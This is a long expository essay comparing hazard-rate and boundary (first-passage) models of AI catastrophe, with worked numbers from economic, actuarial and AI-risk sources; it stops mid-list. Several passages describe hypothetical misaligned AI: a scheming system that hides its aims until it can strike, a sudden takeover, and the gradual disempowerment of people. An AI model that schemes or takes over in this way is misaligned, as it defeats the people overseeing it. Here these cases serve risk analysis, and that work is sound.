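# Hitting probabilities and first-passage times in stochastic models of AI catastrophe

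## Modelling AI catastrophe as a rate or as a boundary

Stochastic models of AI catastrophe treat the date of an irreversible disaster, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI systems, as a random variable. Researchers can either assume that the disaster has some chance of happening each year, as an accident does, or model a fluctuating margin of safety and define the disaster as the first time that margin reaches zero.

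A rate model and a boundary model can agree about the near future but disagree about the long run. Suppose two modellers both put the risk over the next ten years at about 8 percent. The first assumes a constant annual risk, which gives the world a 42 percent chance of getting through a century, about one chance in 5,000 of getting through a millennium, and certain catastrophe eventually. The second assumes a safety margin that fluctuates but grows on average. With the illustrative numbers below, the risk over an unlimited future is then about 20 percent, so humanity probably survives for good. Seeing whether the world gets through the decade would not settle which model is right, since both give that outcome the same probability.

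### Catastrophe at a rate

Radioactive decay is a familiar example of an event modelled as a rate. An atom of caesium-137 has the same chance of decaying in the next minute whether it formed this morning or fifty years ago, and nothing about the atom indicates that it is about to decay. Its *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that it decays now, given that it has not decayed yet. Because the hazard rate is conditional on the atom having survived so far, it stays the same for each remaining atom in a jar, even as decays become rarer because fewer atoms are left.

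*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how a regulator might slow a leading AI company, applies this definition to an irreversible loss of human control over AI. In its worked example, a hazard rate of 0.01 a month for a year gives a probability of about 11 percent. This is slightly less than the 12 percent from adding up the monthly rates, because the loss of control can happen only once.

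The *survival curve* plots, for each future date, the probability that the catastrophe has not happened by then. In a *constant-hazard model* the hazard rate never changes, so the curve decays exponentially towards zero. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, a blog post that began as an internal paper at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, derives this curve by assuming that disasters arrive at a steady rate and that each has the same chance of killing everyone. The hazard rate is then the arrival rate multiplied by that chance, and nothing else about the sizes of the disasters affects it.

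Growiec and Prettner (2025) show in *The Economics of p(doom)* that under a small constant background hazard, extinction is eventually certain and humanity's expected lifespan is one divided by the hazard rate, or about 117 years for the first modeller above. Some readers take this certainty as a reason to distrust the assumption of a constant hazard. In *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum calculated that a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year leaves a chance of roughly 10⁻⁴³ of surviving another million years, and objected that this all but assumes a long-lived technological civilisation to be impossible.

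The certainty, though, comes from assuming that the hazard rate is constant. If the rate falls fast enough, the survival curve levels off above zero. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* gives an example in which a population grows exponentially but disasters reduce it. In some histories the population dies out early, and in many others it grows essentially for ever. The hazard rate falls over time because disasters have to wipe out an ever larger population. A boundary model tracks the size of that population directly.

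### Catastrophe at a boundary

A gambler with a finite bankroll is the everyday example of the boundary model. In *The gambler's ruin*, Naheem (2023) gives the player £1 and a fair coin. Heads wins £1, tails loses £1, and the game stops when the player is broke. The player goes broke with probability 1, even though a lucky run could in principle last for ever. Ruin is certain despite the fair tosses because the game ends at zero but continues at every other sum. Bilkent University's online demonstration, *Gambler's Ruin Model*, simulates a thousand players who start with $100 each and play 400 rounds, and the number of bankruptcies grows even at fair odds.

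If the coin slightly favours the player, ruin is no longer certain. The bankroll tends to grow, and a player who survives the early tosses may never come near zero again. The classical gambler's-ruin formula gives the exact chance of ruin. That chance also depends on how much money is left, whereas a caesium atom has no corresponding quantity that affects its chance of decay. A gambler who bets £1 per toss can lose their last £1 on the next toss, but would need at least 1,000 tosses to lose £1,000.

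The gambler's fortune follows a *random walk*, a path that consists of independent random steps. A *diffusion* is the limit of a random walk with very many, very small steps. Take a safety margin X that starts at 1 and moves once a month, up or down by 0.072, on the toss of a coin that lands "up" 52.9 percent of the time. Its average gain is 0.05 a year. Now let it move every day, by 0.013, with a coin that lands "up" 50.5 percent of the time. The average gain is still 0.05 a year and the spread of outcomes after a year is almost the same, but the individual steps have become hard to see. If the steps keep shrinking in proportion to the square root of the time between them, the walk turns into a diffusion with the equation

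dX = μ dt + σ dW.

Over a short time dt, the margin changes by a steady amount, μ dt, and a random amount, σ dW, where dW is a normally distributed shock with mean zero and variance dt, independent of all earlier shocks. The *drift* μ is the margin's average change per year, and positive drift moves it away from catastrophe. The *volatility* σ is the size of the random fluctuations, and σ² is the variance they add each year. Because the variances of independent shocks add up, the standard deviation grows with the square root of time, so volatility is measured per square root of a year.

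The second modeller uses a starting margin of 1, a drift of 0.05 a year and a volatility of 0.25 per square root of a year. These values are a running example, not estimates.

Zero is an *absorbing boundary*, meaning that once the margin reaches it, no later shock can bring the margin back. The *first-passage time* is the random date at which the margin first reaches zero, though on some paths it never does. The *hitting probability* is the chance that the margin reaches zero, either by a given date or ever. The chance that it ever does is the *lifetime risk*, which is about 20 percent in the running example.

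The lifetime risk stays so far below 100 percent because drift accumulates in proportion to time, and fluctuations only in proportion to its square root. A rough calculation that ignores the boundary gives the margin a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.79 after ten years, 6 and 2.5 after a century, and 51 and 7.9 after a millennium. Most of the danger therefore lies early, before the margin has had time to grow.

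All this depends on the sign of the drift, which Bouthelier-Madre and Escudero (2025) use in *Three-level qualitative classification of financial risks under varying conditions* to grade the risk that a firm defaults. If the drift is towards the boundary, the firm is certain to default and the average waiting time is finite. If the drift is zero, as for the gambler with the fair coin, default is still certain but the average waiting time is infinite. If the drift is away from the boundary, the firm has a positive chance of never defaulting. A boundary model therefore makes eventual catastrophe certain, as a constant hazard does, if it assumes that the margin does not grow on average.

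A boundary model also has a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit time that a margin that has not yet hit zero will do so in the next moment. This rate is calculated from the model, whereas a constant-hazard model assumes it from the start. The calculated rate changes over time, depending on how far the surviving paths are from zero.

### Boundary models in other fields

Actuaries were among the first to model failure as reaching a boundary. In ruin theory, which dates from the early twentieth century, an insurer's reserves drift upwards with premiums and drop with claims, and the insurer fails when its reserves run out.

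Finance applied the idea to the default of firms. As Bouthelier-Madre and Escudero recount, Robert Merton's original model allowed default only on the day the debt fell due. The later model of Fischer Black and John Cox lets a firm default as soon as the value of its assets first touches a threshold. *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (2026) applies the same equation to an investor, with the logarithm of wealth as the moving quantity and a minimum level of wealth as the boundary. In practice, credit analysts also use intensity-based models, in which default arrives at a hazard rate, so the choice between a rate and a boundary is an old one in finance.

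Biologists have used diffusions to model the extinction of animal populations. *Stationary moments, diffusion limits, and extinction times for logistic growth* (2017) compares a population that suffers random catastrophes with one under continuous environmental noise, holding average population size equal. The population with catastrophes went extinct sooner, but the difference disappeared as the catastrophe model approached its diffusion limit. A diffusion can therefore match the average behaviour of a process with sudden jumps and still understate its danger. Palaeobiologists also use random walks as null models, and SERC's classroom exercise *Extinction is Forever* has students walk one on foot before they program it.

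The mathematics applies well beyond ruin and death. In *Efficient Inference in First Passage Time Models*, Liu, Fengler and colleagues (2025) give the firing of a neuron and the moment a stock reaches a given price as examples. They study how long people take to choose between two options in a psychological experiment, modelling each choice as evidence that accumulates until it reaches a threshold.

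### The literature on AI risk

Most formal work on AI risk uses hazard rates, and explicit boundary models are rare. Two papers on pacing and restraint in AI development, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), are typical. In both, the hazard rate depends on the capability of the most advanced model and on how fast capability grows, and it is scaled down as safety knowledge accumulates. In both baselines, unrestrained development has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, and a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

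That 75 percent covers only the takeoff period. Gan takes this to run from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is about a year and a half at full speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes outright that the danger ends when takeoff does. This is reasonable for a question about the next few years, but the two modellers disagree about the long run, and the paper handles that period by assumption.

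*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster technological development can raise the risk per period in the short run while lowering the chance that a catastrophe ever occurs. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) assigns credences to six premises instead of modelling a rate or a boundary, and arrives at a probability of roughly 5 percent for an existential catastrophe by 2070.

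Hazard rates are attractive because rates from separate sources add up, and nobody has to define or measure a safety margin. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that a scheming AI system, one that hides its aims until it can act on them, would avoid giving any sign of when it might strike, so a memoryless arrival process may describe it well. If this is right, a model in which a visible margin shrinks before the disaster does not fit this kind of catastrophe.

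A boundary looks like a better model for slow erosion. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, which are abrupt events such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a trigger, perhaps a modest one, causes an irreversible collapse. Resilience that wears down to a critical threshold resembles a shrinking safety margin, but Kasirzadeh does not turn it into a stochastic model. Growiec and Prettner formalise one such case, the mounting side effects of AI-driven growth, which they explicitly classify as accumulative in Kasirzadeh's sense. However, they model it as a hazard rate that rises with consumption. Past damage does not enter their formula separately, so two histories with the same consumption today face the same hazard today.

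A few works come closer to modelling a boundary. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, uses a random parameter, which could represent computing resources or the intensity of attacks on a system, and a critical value beyond which the system jumps to a catastrophic state. The parameter has a probability distribution but does not change over time, and Perrier leaves stochastic dynamics to future work. Carpenter and colleagues model losses from AI catastrophes over time, with a drift, a volatility and sudden jumps, but include no boundary. They take this form from insurance mathematics and use it to estimate the size of losses rather than the date of a final one. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, use hitting times in a model of automated guardrails for AI agents, but they study the financial system rather than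 human survival.

Informal writing uses the vocabulary more freely. *The lethal reality hypothesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls extinction an "absorbing state". *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* sketches models in which civilisation moves between states with different prospects of survival.

Most of the theorems for a boundary model of AI catastrophe therefore have to come from probability, finance and conservation biology. These theorems are well established, but AI risk may not behave like the process they describe, and results from applying them to AI are not published findings about AI.

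The choice of model affects three questions. The first is what someone has to believe about drift and volatility to expect permanent survival. The second concerns the *time of perils*, the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues from a constant level of risk that pessimism tends to weaken the case for reducing that risk. In a boundary model, a growing margin might produce the fall in risk that a constant rate rules out. The third question is what policy should target. Policy can only lower the hazard rate in a constant-hazard model, but in a boundary model it can make the margin grow faster or reduce its volatility, and it is not obvious when reducing volatility does more good.

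## Setting up the constant-hazard baseline

Forecasters usually state the risk of catastrophe as a probability over some period, such as 10 percent by 2100. A rate model uses a hazard instead, and a short formula converts one into the other.

### From probabilities to hazards and back

Divide the period into many short intervals of length Δ. If the hazard rate in one of them is λ, the world survives it with probability 1 − λΔ, which for a small Δ is almost exactly e^(−λΔ). Multiplying the survival probabilities of all the intervals adds up their exponents. The world therefore survives the whole period with probability e^(−H), where the *cumulative hazard* H is the sum of λΔ over the intervals, or the area under the hazard curve. The probability of catastrophe is

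P = 1 − e^(−H), and conversely H = −ln(1 − P).

If the hazard rate is constant, the cumulative hazard H is the rate multiplied by the length of the period. H is close to the probability P when P is small. For example, a 5 percent risk is a cumulative hazard of 0.051. The difference becomes large as P approaches its maximum of 1, because H has no upper limit.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project uses the example of a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover during an 18-month takeoff at full speed. The group stresses how uncertain it is about this figure, which gives H = −ln(0.25) = 1.386, an average of 0.077 a month. Halving the hazard throughout would reduce H to 0.693 and the probability to 50 percent, rather than to 37.5 percent.

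The other figure is a cap on the risk each leading company may create, for example 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors. One company at its limit for a year matches Gan's worked example, with H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. Three companies at their limits for a year give a combined H of 0.36 and a probability of 30 percent. The AI Futures Project concedes that the cap is very loose by ordinary standards, and cites the American aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. The cap is equivalent to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, some 14,000 times higher than that limit.

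A probability for a whole period determines the cumulative hazard H, but not how the hazard is spread over the period. If the hazard were constant, the 75 percent would mean a 50 percent risk in the first nine months and, if the world survived those, a 50 percent risk in the next nine. The AI Futures Project thinks the early stages may be safer than that. In the scenario that Gan builds on its figures, the hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 per month, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months.

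### The Simple Model

A well-known argument about the value of the future uses centuries instead of months as the time step. Thorstad calls the underlying model the Simple Model and credits it to Thomas Adamczewski and Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*. In this model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same probability, r, of an existential catastrophe. All such catastrophes are extinctions, so nothing of value follows them.

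Humanity survives the first i centuries with probability (1 − r)^i. The expected value of the future is therefore a geometric series:

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20 percent a century, the future is worth 4v, or four times the value of a single century. At 0.1 percent, it is worth 999v. If the hazard is constant and the chance of surviving the century is 42 percent, then r = 0.58 and the whole future is worth about 0.7v.

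Now suppose that some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves all later risks alone. Every term of the series contains one factor for surviving this century, and only that factor changes. The new value is

V′ = v[1 − (1 − f)r]/r.

Subtracting V leaves V′ − V = v · fr/r = fv, so r cancels. With r = 20 percent and f = 10 percent, this century's risk falls to 18 percent and the value of the future rises from 4v to 4.1v, a gain of 0.1v. With r = 2 percent, the same proportional cut raises the value from 49v to 49.1v, also a gain of 0.1v.

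The action raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. A world that survives gets v for this century and an expected v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, for a total of v/r. The action is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv. The risk r cancels because a higher risk increases the action's effect on survival but shortens the expected future in the same proportion. Even eliminating this century's risk (f = 1) is worth only v.

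This is a problem for the argument that risk reduction has astronomical value because the risk is so high. A later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, relaxes the assumptions one at a time. If the action lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. A one-point cut is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20 percent and 0.5v when it is 2 percent. The table gives the value of a 10 percent proportional cut under other assumptions.

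| Assumption | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in this century only, all centuries equally valuable | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Cut in this century only, value growing linearly | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Cut in this century only, value growing quadratically | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cut in every century, all centuries equally valuable | 0.56v | 5.6v | 56v |

Growth in the value of future centuries and lasting cuts in risk both increase the value of reducing existential risk, but they increase it far more for optimists, who think the risk is low, than for pessimists, who think it is high. Thorstad considers the time-of-perils hypothesis the pessimist's best reply, but he doubts the hypothesis is true.

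The result applies to cuts in probability and holds only approximately for cuts in the hazard rate. By the conversion formula, a policy that lowers this century's hazard rate by a tenth is worth nearly 0.1v when the risk is small, but only about 0.05v when the risk is 75 percent. This application of the Simple Model is not a published result. It makes the model slightly less favourable to pessimists, because the same proportional cut in the hazard rate removes a smaller fraction of the risk when the risk is large.

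### Hazards that respond to growth

Economists who study AI have kept the hazard rate but dropped the assumption that it must last forever. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) lets society choose how long to use advanced AI. Using it for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate, and the world survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is a constant hazard rate. Both the growth and the danger stop when society stops using the AI.

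Running AI for longer is worthwhile as long as the extra growth outweighs the extra risk of losing everything. The two are balanced when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals g/δ. Jones estimates that this value is currently about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and annual consumption is around $40,000. The value rises as people get richer, because additional consumption matters less to them.

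With growth of 10 percent and a hazard of 1 percent a year, g/δ is 10. If utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, society should run AI for 40 years. Consumption then grows 55-fold, with a one-in-three risk of extinction (H = 0.4). At a hazard of 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is below the threshold of 6, so society should stop at once. If the benefits of consumption diminish faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2), society should run AI for only 4.5 years even at the 1 percent hazard, with a total risk of 4 percent. Jones made up both hazard rates for illustration. In this exercise, the best policy depends sharply on those rates and on risk aversion, a preference parameter unrelated to AI.

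In a second model, Jones replaces the hazard rate with a one-time extinction risk when AI is adopted. With risk aversion of 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent for 10 percent growth. If AI also halves ordinary mortality, the limit rises to 29 percent, because longer lives and a lower risk of extinction are gains of the same kind.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values avoiding a 1 percent risk of death at about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the paper's scenarios, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight. The Simple Model's modest fv therefore undercuts the claim that the distant future makes the benefits of such spending astronomical, but it is not an argument against the spending itself.

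Growiec and Prettner object to treating AI as a one-off gamble, because an AI system that is safe when it takes over may become dangerous later. In their scenario of mounting side effects, a society that notices the danger can lower the hazard by spending more on safety. An AI system whose values became fixed before the danger was apparent might never do so, in which case extinction becomes certain in the long run.

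Growiec and Prettner use two fairly mild links between consumption and hazard in their calculations. In the first, the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, so under steady exponential growth it rises linearly and the cumulative hazard grows with the square of time. If, for illustration, the hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.0001 each year, the probability of extinction is 12 percent after 50 years, 39 percent after 100 and 86 percent after 200. In the second, the hazard levels off at an upper limit, so the model eventually behaves like a constant-hazard model with that limit as its rate.

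The cumulative hazard also shows how fast a hazard must fall to leave a chance of permanent survival. That chance is e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard over all future time, so it is above zero exactly when H is finite. If the hazard starts at 0.0085 a year and halves every 50 years, H is 0.61 and humanity has a 54 percent chance of permanent survival. If the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, H is infinite. Growiec and Prettner point out that extinction is then certain but the expected lifespan is infinite. The same is true of ruin for the gambler with the fair coin.

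### State hazard and step hazard

None of these models distinguishes the danger of having powerful AI from the danger of building it. Gan does, using a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *State hazard* is the danger per month of operating a model of a given capability, which gets more chances to act against its developers the longer it runs. *Step hazard* is the danger per unit of capability gained, and comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. If F is the capability of the best model and S the stock of safety knowledge, the hazard rate is

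λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S),

where h is state hazard and k is step hazard, both before any protection. Safety knowledge scales both down by the same factor.

If we leave out safety knowledge, the total hazard over the takeoff is the sum of a step part and a state part. The step part is the integral of k(F) · dF/dt over time, which equals the integral of k(F) over capability, so a slowdown doesn't change it. The state part is the integral of h(F) over time, which a slowdown increases by lengthening the time spent at each capability level.

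Suppose that each kind of hazard contributes half of the 1.386 at full speed, and that safety research achieves nothing. Halving the speed at every level doubles the state part to 1.386 and leaves the step part at 0.693. The probability of catastrophe rises from 75 to 87.5 percent. Slowing down therefore reduces it only if the extra time produces enough safety knowledge.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that step hazard is proportional to speed, which Gan lists among the model's limits. If a step is more dangerous when rushed than when there is time for testing, slowing down also reduces step hazard. That seems plausible for AI, and it would make the case for slowing down stronger than the formula implies.

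The effect of a pause also depends on when it begins. In Gan's scenario, a one-month pause at the start adds about 0.002 of state hazard, since the first model is fairly safe, and the knowledge gained removes about 0.11 from later hazard. The probability of catastrophe drops from 75 to 72 percent. A pause that begins after month 15.9 raises the probability, because by then the model in operation is dangerous and little of the takeoff is left to benefit from the knowledge gained.

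Gan's main policy therefore begins with 12 months in which the laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety research and does not advance capability. Its computing power quadruples over that year, so it can then follow the original 18-month path with one eighth of its capacity instead of half, and it gives the rest to safety research. The takeoff ends after 30 months. Customers receive nothing until then, so they lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. The probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed.

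The 8 percent assumes that safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as in Gan's central case, in which the policy leaves a risk of 2 percent. However, the central case relies on the AI Futures Project's judgement that capping risk could reduce the 75 percent to about 40 percent, which Gan treats as the effect of a one-year pause. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard. The starting figure is also contestable, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* treats 75 percent as the top of a range that starts at 25 percent. The difference between 75 and 8 percent is best read as what early learning could achieve if its results carry over to later models.

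The policy also keeps the hazard below 0.0492 a month, but a hazard at that ceiling for all 30 months would add up to 1.476, or a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The risk is low because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of that time.

### Several risks at once

Ord's *The Precipice* puts the total existential risk over a century, from AI and other dangers, at about one in six. Ismam, an Effective Altruism Forum contributor with an actuarial background, used Ord's estimates to build a continuous-time Markov chain. This kind of model jumps at random between states, at rates that depend on the current state and perhaps the date, but not on how it got there. The world begins in one state, and each kind of catastrophe is another state from which it cannot return. If the rates are constant, this is the constant-hazard model.

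Ismam converts each of Ord's probabilities into a rate and then chooses how that rate changes over time. Asteroids and engineered pandemics have constant rates, the risk of nuclear war peaks in mid-century, and AI risk grows exponentially. The post describes AI risk as doubling every five years, but its starting rate gives Ord's 10 percent only if the doubling time is ten years. The combined risk is 17.8 percent over the century, and the expected time until catastrophe is 194 years. About half of this figure comes from the years after the first century, when the model holds AI risk at its end-of-century level, so it depends heavily on a period for which Ord gave no estimate.

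The chain is useful for risks that compete. Considered alone, nuclear war has a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity in this model, but eliminating it lowers the total risk by only 0.08 percentage points, because another catastrophe happens instead in some of the histories that nuclear war would have ended.

A commenter on the post objected that Ord's probabilities already include uncertainty about the true rates, so compounding them across centuries overstates the risk. Suppose that a 20 percent risk per century means an even chance that the risk is 40 percent or zero. Simple compounding gives a 36 percent risk over two centuries, but the correct figure is 32 percent, because a world that survives the first century is more likely to be one where the risk is zero. The objection is right, and it also applies to the Simple Model whenever r is an average over unknown rates.

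### No memory of near misses

Ismam recognises that a Markov chain has no memory, but considers this harmless because every existential risk that came to mind seemed memoryless. Memorylessness is doubtful for Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophes, in which damage builds up.

The economic models have the same gap. Their hazards are constant, or depend on consumption or on the capability and safety knowledge that follow from a chosen policy. A planner could write all of these down in advance, and chance decides only the date of the catastrophe. In Gan's model, early safety research protects every later AI model, so the hazard depends on past research, but it still doesn't depend on past chance events. Two worlds that have followed the same policy face the same hazard, even if one of them nearly lost control of its AI systems last year.

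Ismam suggests a partial remedy: adding "elevated" states, such as a world with 3°C of warming, from which catastrophe is more likely. If a modeller adds many such states and orders them by danger, so that the world moves up or down one state at a time, the chain becomes the gambler's random walk, with catastrophe at zero.

A near miss can change the actual danger in a boundary model, whereas in a hazard model it can change only the forecast, as evidence that the rate is higher than people thought. Suppose that in the running example a few unlucky years reduce the safety margin from 1 to 0.2, while drift and volatility stay the same. The lifetime risk rises from about 20 percent to about 73 percent. After the same years, a modeller who was certain of a constant hazard would still put the risk for the next decade at 8 percent.

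## Choosing the quantity that moves and the boundary it can hit

The running example reduces the state of the world to one number, a safety margin that starts at 1 and means catastrophe at 0. Before calculating anything, a modeller has to decide what this number measures and where its zero lies. The position of zero affects the probabilities because it determines how far away the catastrophe is. The choice of unit does not affect them. Measuring the margin in tenths gives a starting margin of 10, a drift of 0.5 and a volatility of 2.5, but every probability stays the same.

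### Three candidates for the margin

The literature on AI risk contains no ready-made margin, but at least three quantities could serve as one.

| Candidate | What one could observe | Positive drift | Sources of volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards minus what AI capabilities demand of them | Capability tests; trials of monitoring and containment | Safeguards improve faster than the demands on them grow | Surprise gains in capability; newly found flaws and fixes |
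| Human share of control over institutions | Labour's share of income; who makes decisions in firms and governments | People gain influence relative to AI systems | Waves of automation; recessions; changes of government |
| Society's resilience to shocks | Recovery times after outages and crises; reserves; public trust | Repair outpaces damage | Runs of bad or quiet years |

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a quantity close to the first candidate. Their *capability–control gap* is the capability of AI systems minus the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical systems to monitor, constrain and interrupt them. With its sign reversed, the gap looks like a safety margin. But they warn that neither quantity has an agreed measure, and that the size of the gap does not show whether control is adequate. Safeguards may still suffice as the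 gap widens, or already be inadequate while it stays the same. A modeller therefore has to translate capabilities into the level of safeguards they require and subtract that level from the existing safeguards, so that zero is the point at which safeguards only just suffice.

The volatility of this margin depends on whether its two parts move together. If safeguards have volatility σₛ, demands have volatility σ_d and the correlation between their shocks is ρ, then

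σ² = σₛ² + σ_d² − 2ρσₛσ_d.

If each part has a volatility of 0.2, the margin has a volatility of 0.28 when the shocks are independent, but only about 0.15 when their correlation is 0.7. The correlation would be positive if developers responded to each surprise in capability with extra work on safeguards.

A margin of this kind can be wide because safeguards are strong or because AI systems cannot yet do much. Recent evidence points to the second reason. The AI company Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, rated as low the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed with that rating as a best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but mainly because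 the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the company's own account.

If the margin exists because capability is limited, growing capability will close it unless safeguards keep up. Suppose, for illustration, that the margin is 1, demands grow by 0.3 a year and safeguards improve by 0.1 a year. The drift is then −0.2 a year, and the margin lasts five years on average. A second world could have the same margin today but strong safeguards that improve as fast as demands grow, so its drift would be zero. The two worlds would look the same in an assessment of current risk.

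Measuring the drift is harder still. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's rating for misalignment rose from "very low" in its first risk report to "low" in its second. The change is in the expected direction, but two verbal ratings are not enough to calculate a yearly rate. It is also not always clear when a system has passed a warning level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

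The second candidate, the human share of control, has a longer statistical record. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note that pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and that consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70 percent. They argue that the economy has served human interests because it needed human workers, and that AI could remove this need. The two series suggest almost no drift and little volatility, but they come from a period when the need existed, so they are poor evidence about the drift without it.

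A diffusion with constant drift and volatility can move any distance in either direction, but a share must stay between zero and 100 percent. One remedy is to model the logarithm of the ratio of the share to a critical level. Suppose, for illustration, that people lose control irreversibly once labour's share falls to 20 percent. With the share at 60 percent today, the margin is ln(60/20), or about 1.10. If the share shrinks by 2 percent of itself each year, its drift on this scale is about −0.02, and it reaches the critical level in about 55 years if nothing disturbs it.

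Even a good measure of income could fail to reflect a loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues describe *relative disempowerment*, in which people keep substantial wealth and purchasing power while AI systems make a growing proportion of economic decisions. GDP might rise rapidly throughout. A modeller who used household consumption as the margin would then see positive drift even as the boundary, loss of control, got closer.

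The third candidate is resilience, which comes from Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative catastrophe. It measures how large a shock society could absorb without collapsing for good. Kasirzadeh suggests that researchers could set a critical level from risk assessments, historical precedents and expert judgement, and revise it as conditions change, but does not propose one. Recovery times after real crises would be useful data, although most crises test only one part of society. For example, a country may restore its power grid quickly and still have institutions that few people trust.

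### Which catastrophes approach the boundary gradually

A boundary model requires a quantity that shrinks before the catastrophe. Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophes meet this condition most clearly. A diagram in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* shows such a catastrophe as a zigzag, with local recoveries but a rising trend in fragility. Turned upside down, the zigzag resembles a path of a diffusion with negative drift. But Kasirzadeh intends the diagram as a qualitative illustration, and its time axis has no units.

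The paper's 2040 scenario shows how the damage might build up. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs. Society could survive any one of these problems, but together they weaken the systems that would help it recover from the next one.

This interaction is a reason to be cautious with the simplest boundary model, which assumes constant drift and independent shocks. In Kasirzadeh's account, failures spread through connected systems and amplify one another. The drift would then worsen as the margin shrinks, and one bad year would make another more likely. The simplest model would therefore understate the danger when the margin is near zero.

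A boundary model can suit even a decisive, or abrupt, catastrophe if a long decline precedes it. A takeover might last only days but follow years in which safeguards fell further behind capabilities. The choice of model depends on whether the margin passed through every value between its starting point and zero, and whether anyone could in principle have observed this.

In some scenarios the margin would not move continuously. Anthropic says one limitation of its own assessment is that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". If a single training run takes a model from harmless to uncontrollable, the margin skips the intermediate values, which a diffusion cannot do.

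Gradual disempowerment is the opposite case, a slow adverse drift that requires no sudden leap or coordinated betrayal by AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep societal systems aligned with their interests both explicitly, through actions such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because economies, states and cultures depend on their labour and thought. Competition then pushes firms to hand work and decisions to cheaper and faster AI systems. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens, and companies can use their growing economic power to influence regulation and public opinion. The loss of human influence over one system therefore speeds up its loss in the others.

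The argument also explains why past setbacks were not permanent. Governments and economies have often treated people terribly, but they relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. In a boundary model, this dependence is a restoring force that pushes the margin back up after a fall, and replacing human labour would weaken that force.

If the drift towards the boundary lasted indefinitely, catastrophe would be certain, and the fluctuations would affect only its date. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial rather than certain, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. The outcome depends mainly on whether societies would notice the loss of control and reverse it while people still had enough influence to do so. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would, because resistance in one area meets pressure from the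 others. For instance, a government that wants to protect human jobs may face pressure from companies that profit from replacing workers.

The candidate quantities can also move together. Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that AI agents are much more capable than they are reliable, and that this gap protects against a sudden takeover for now. Skorburg also argues that the gap will not last and that most ways of making AI reliable will involve rebuilding human work around it, which is more worrying to Skorburg than a rebellion. On this view, making AI reliable in this way would shrink both the margin of safeguards and the human share of control, so a model that tracked only one would leave out part of the danger.

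### Whether the boundary is absorbing

The mathematics of first passage assumes that nothing can reverse a catastrophe. How safe that assumption is depends on the catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three endpoints:

- Human extinction, in which no member of the species is left.
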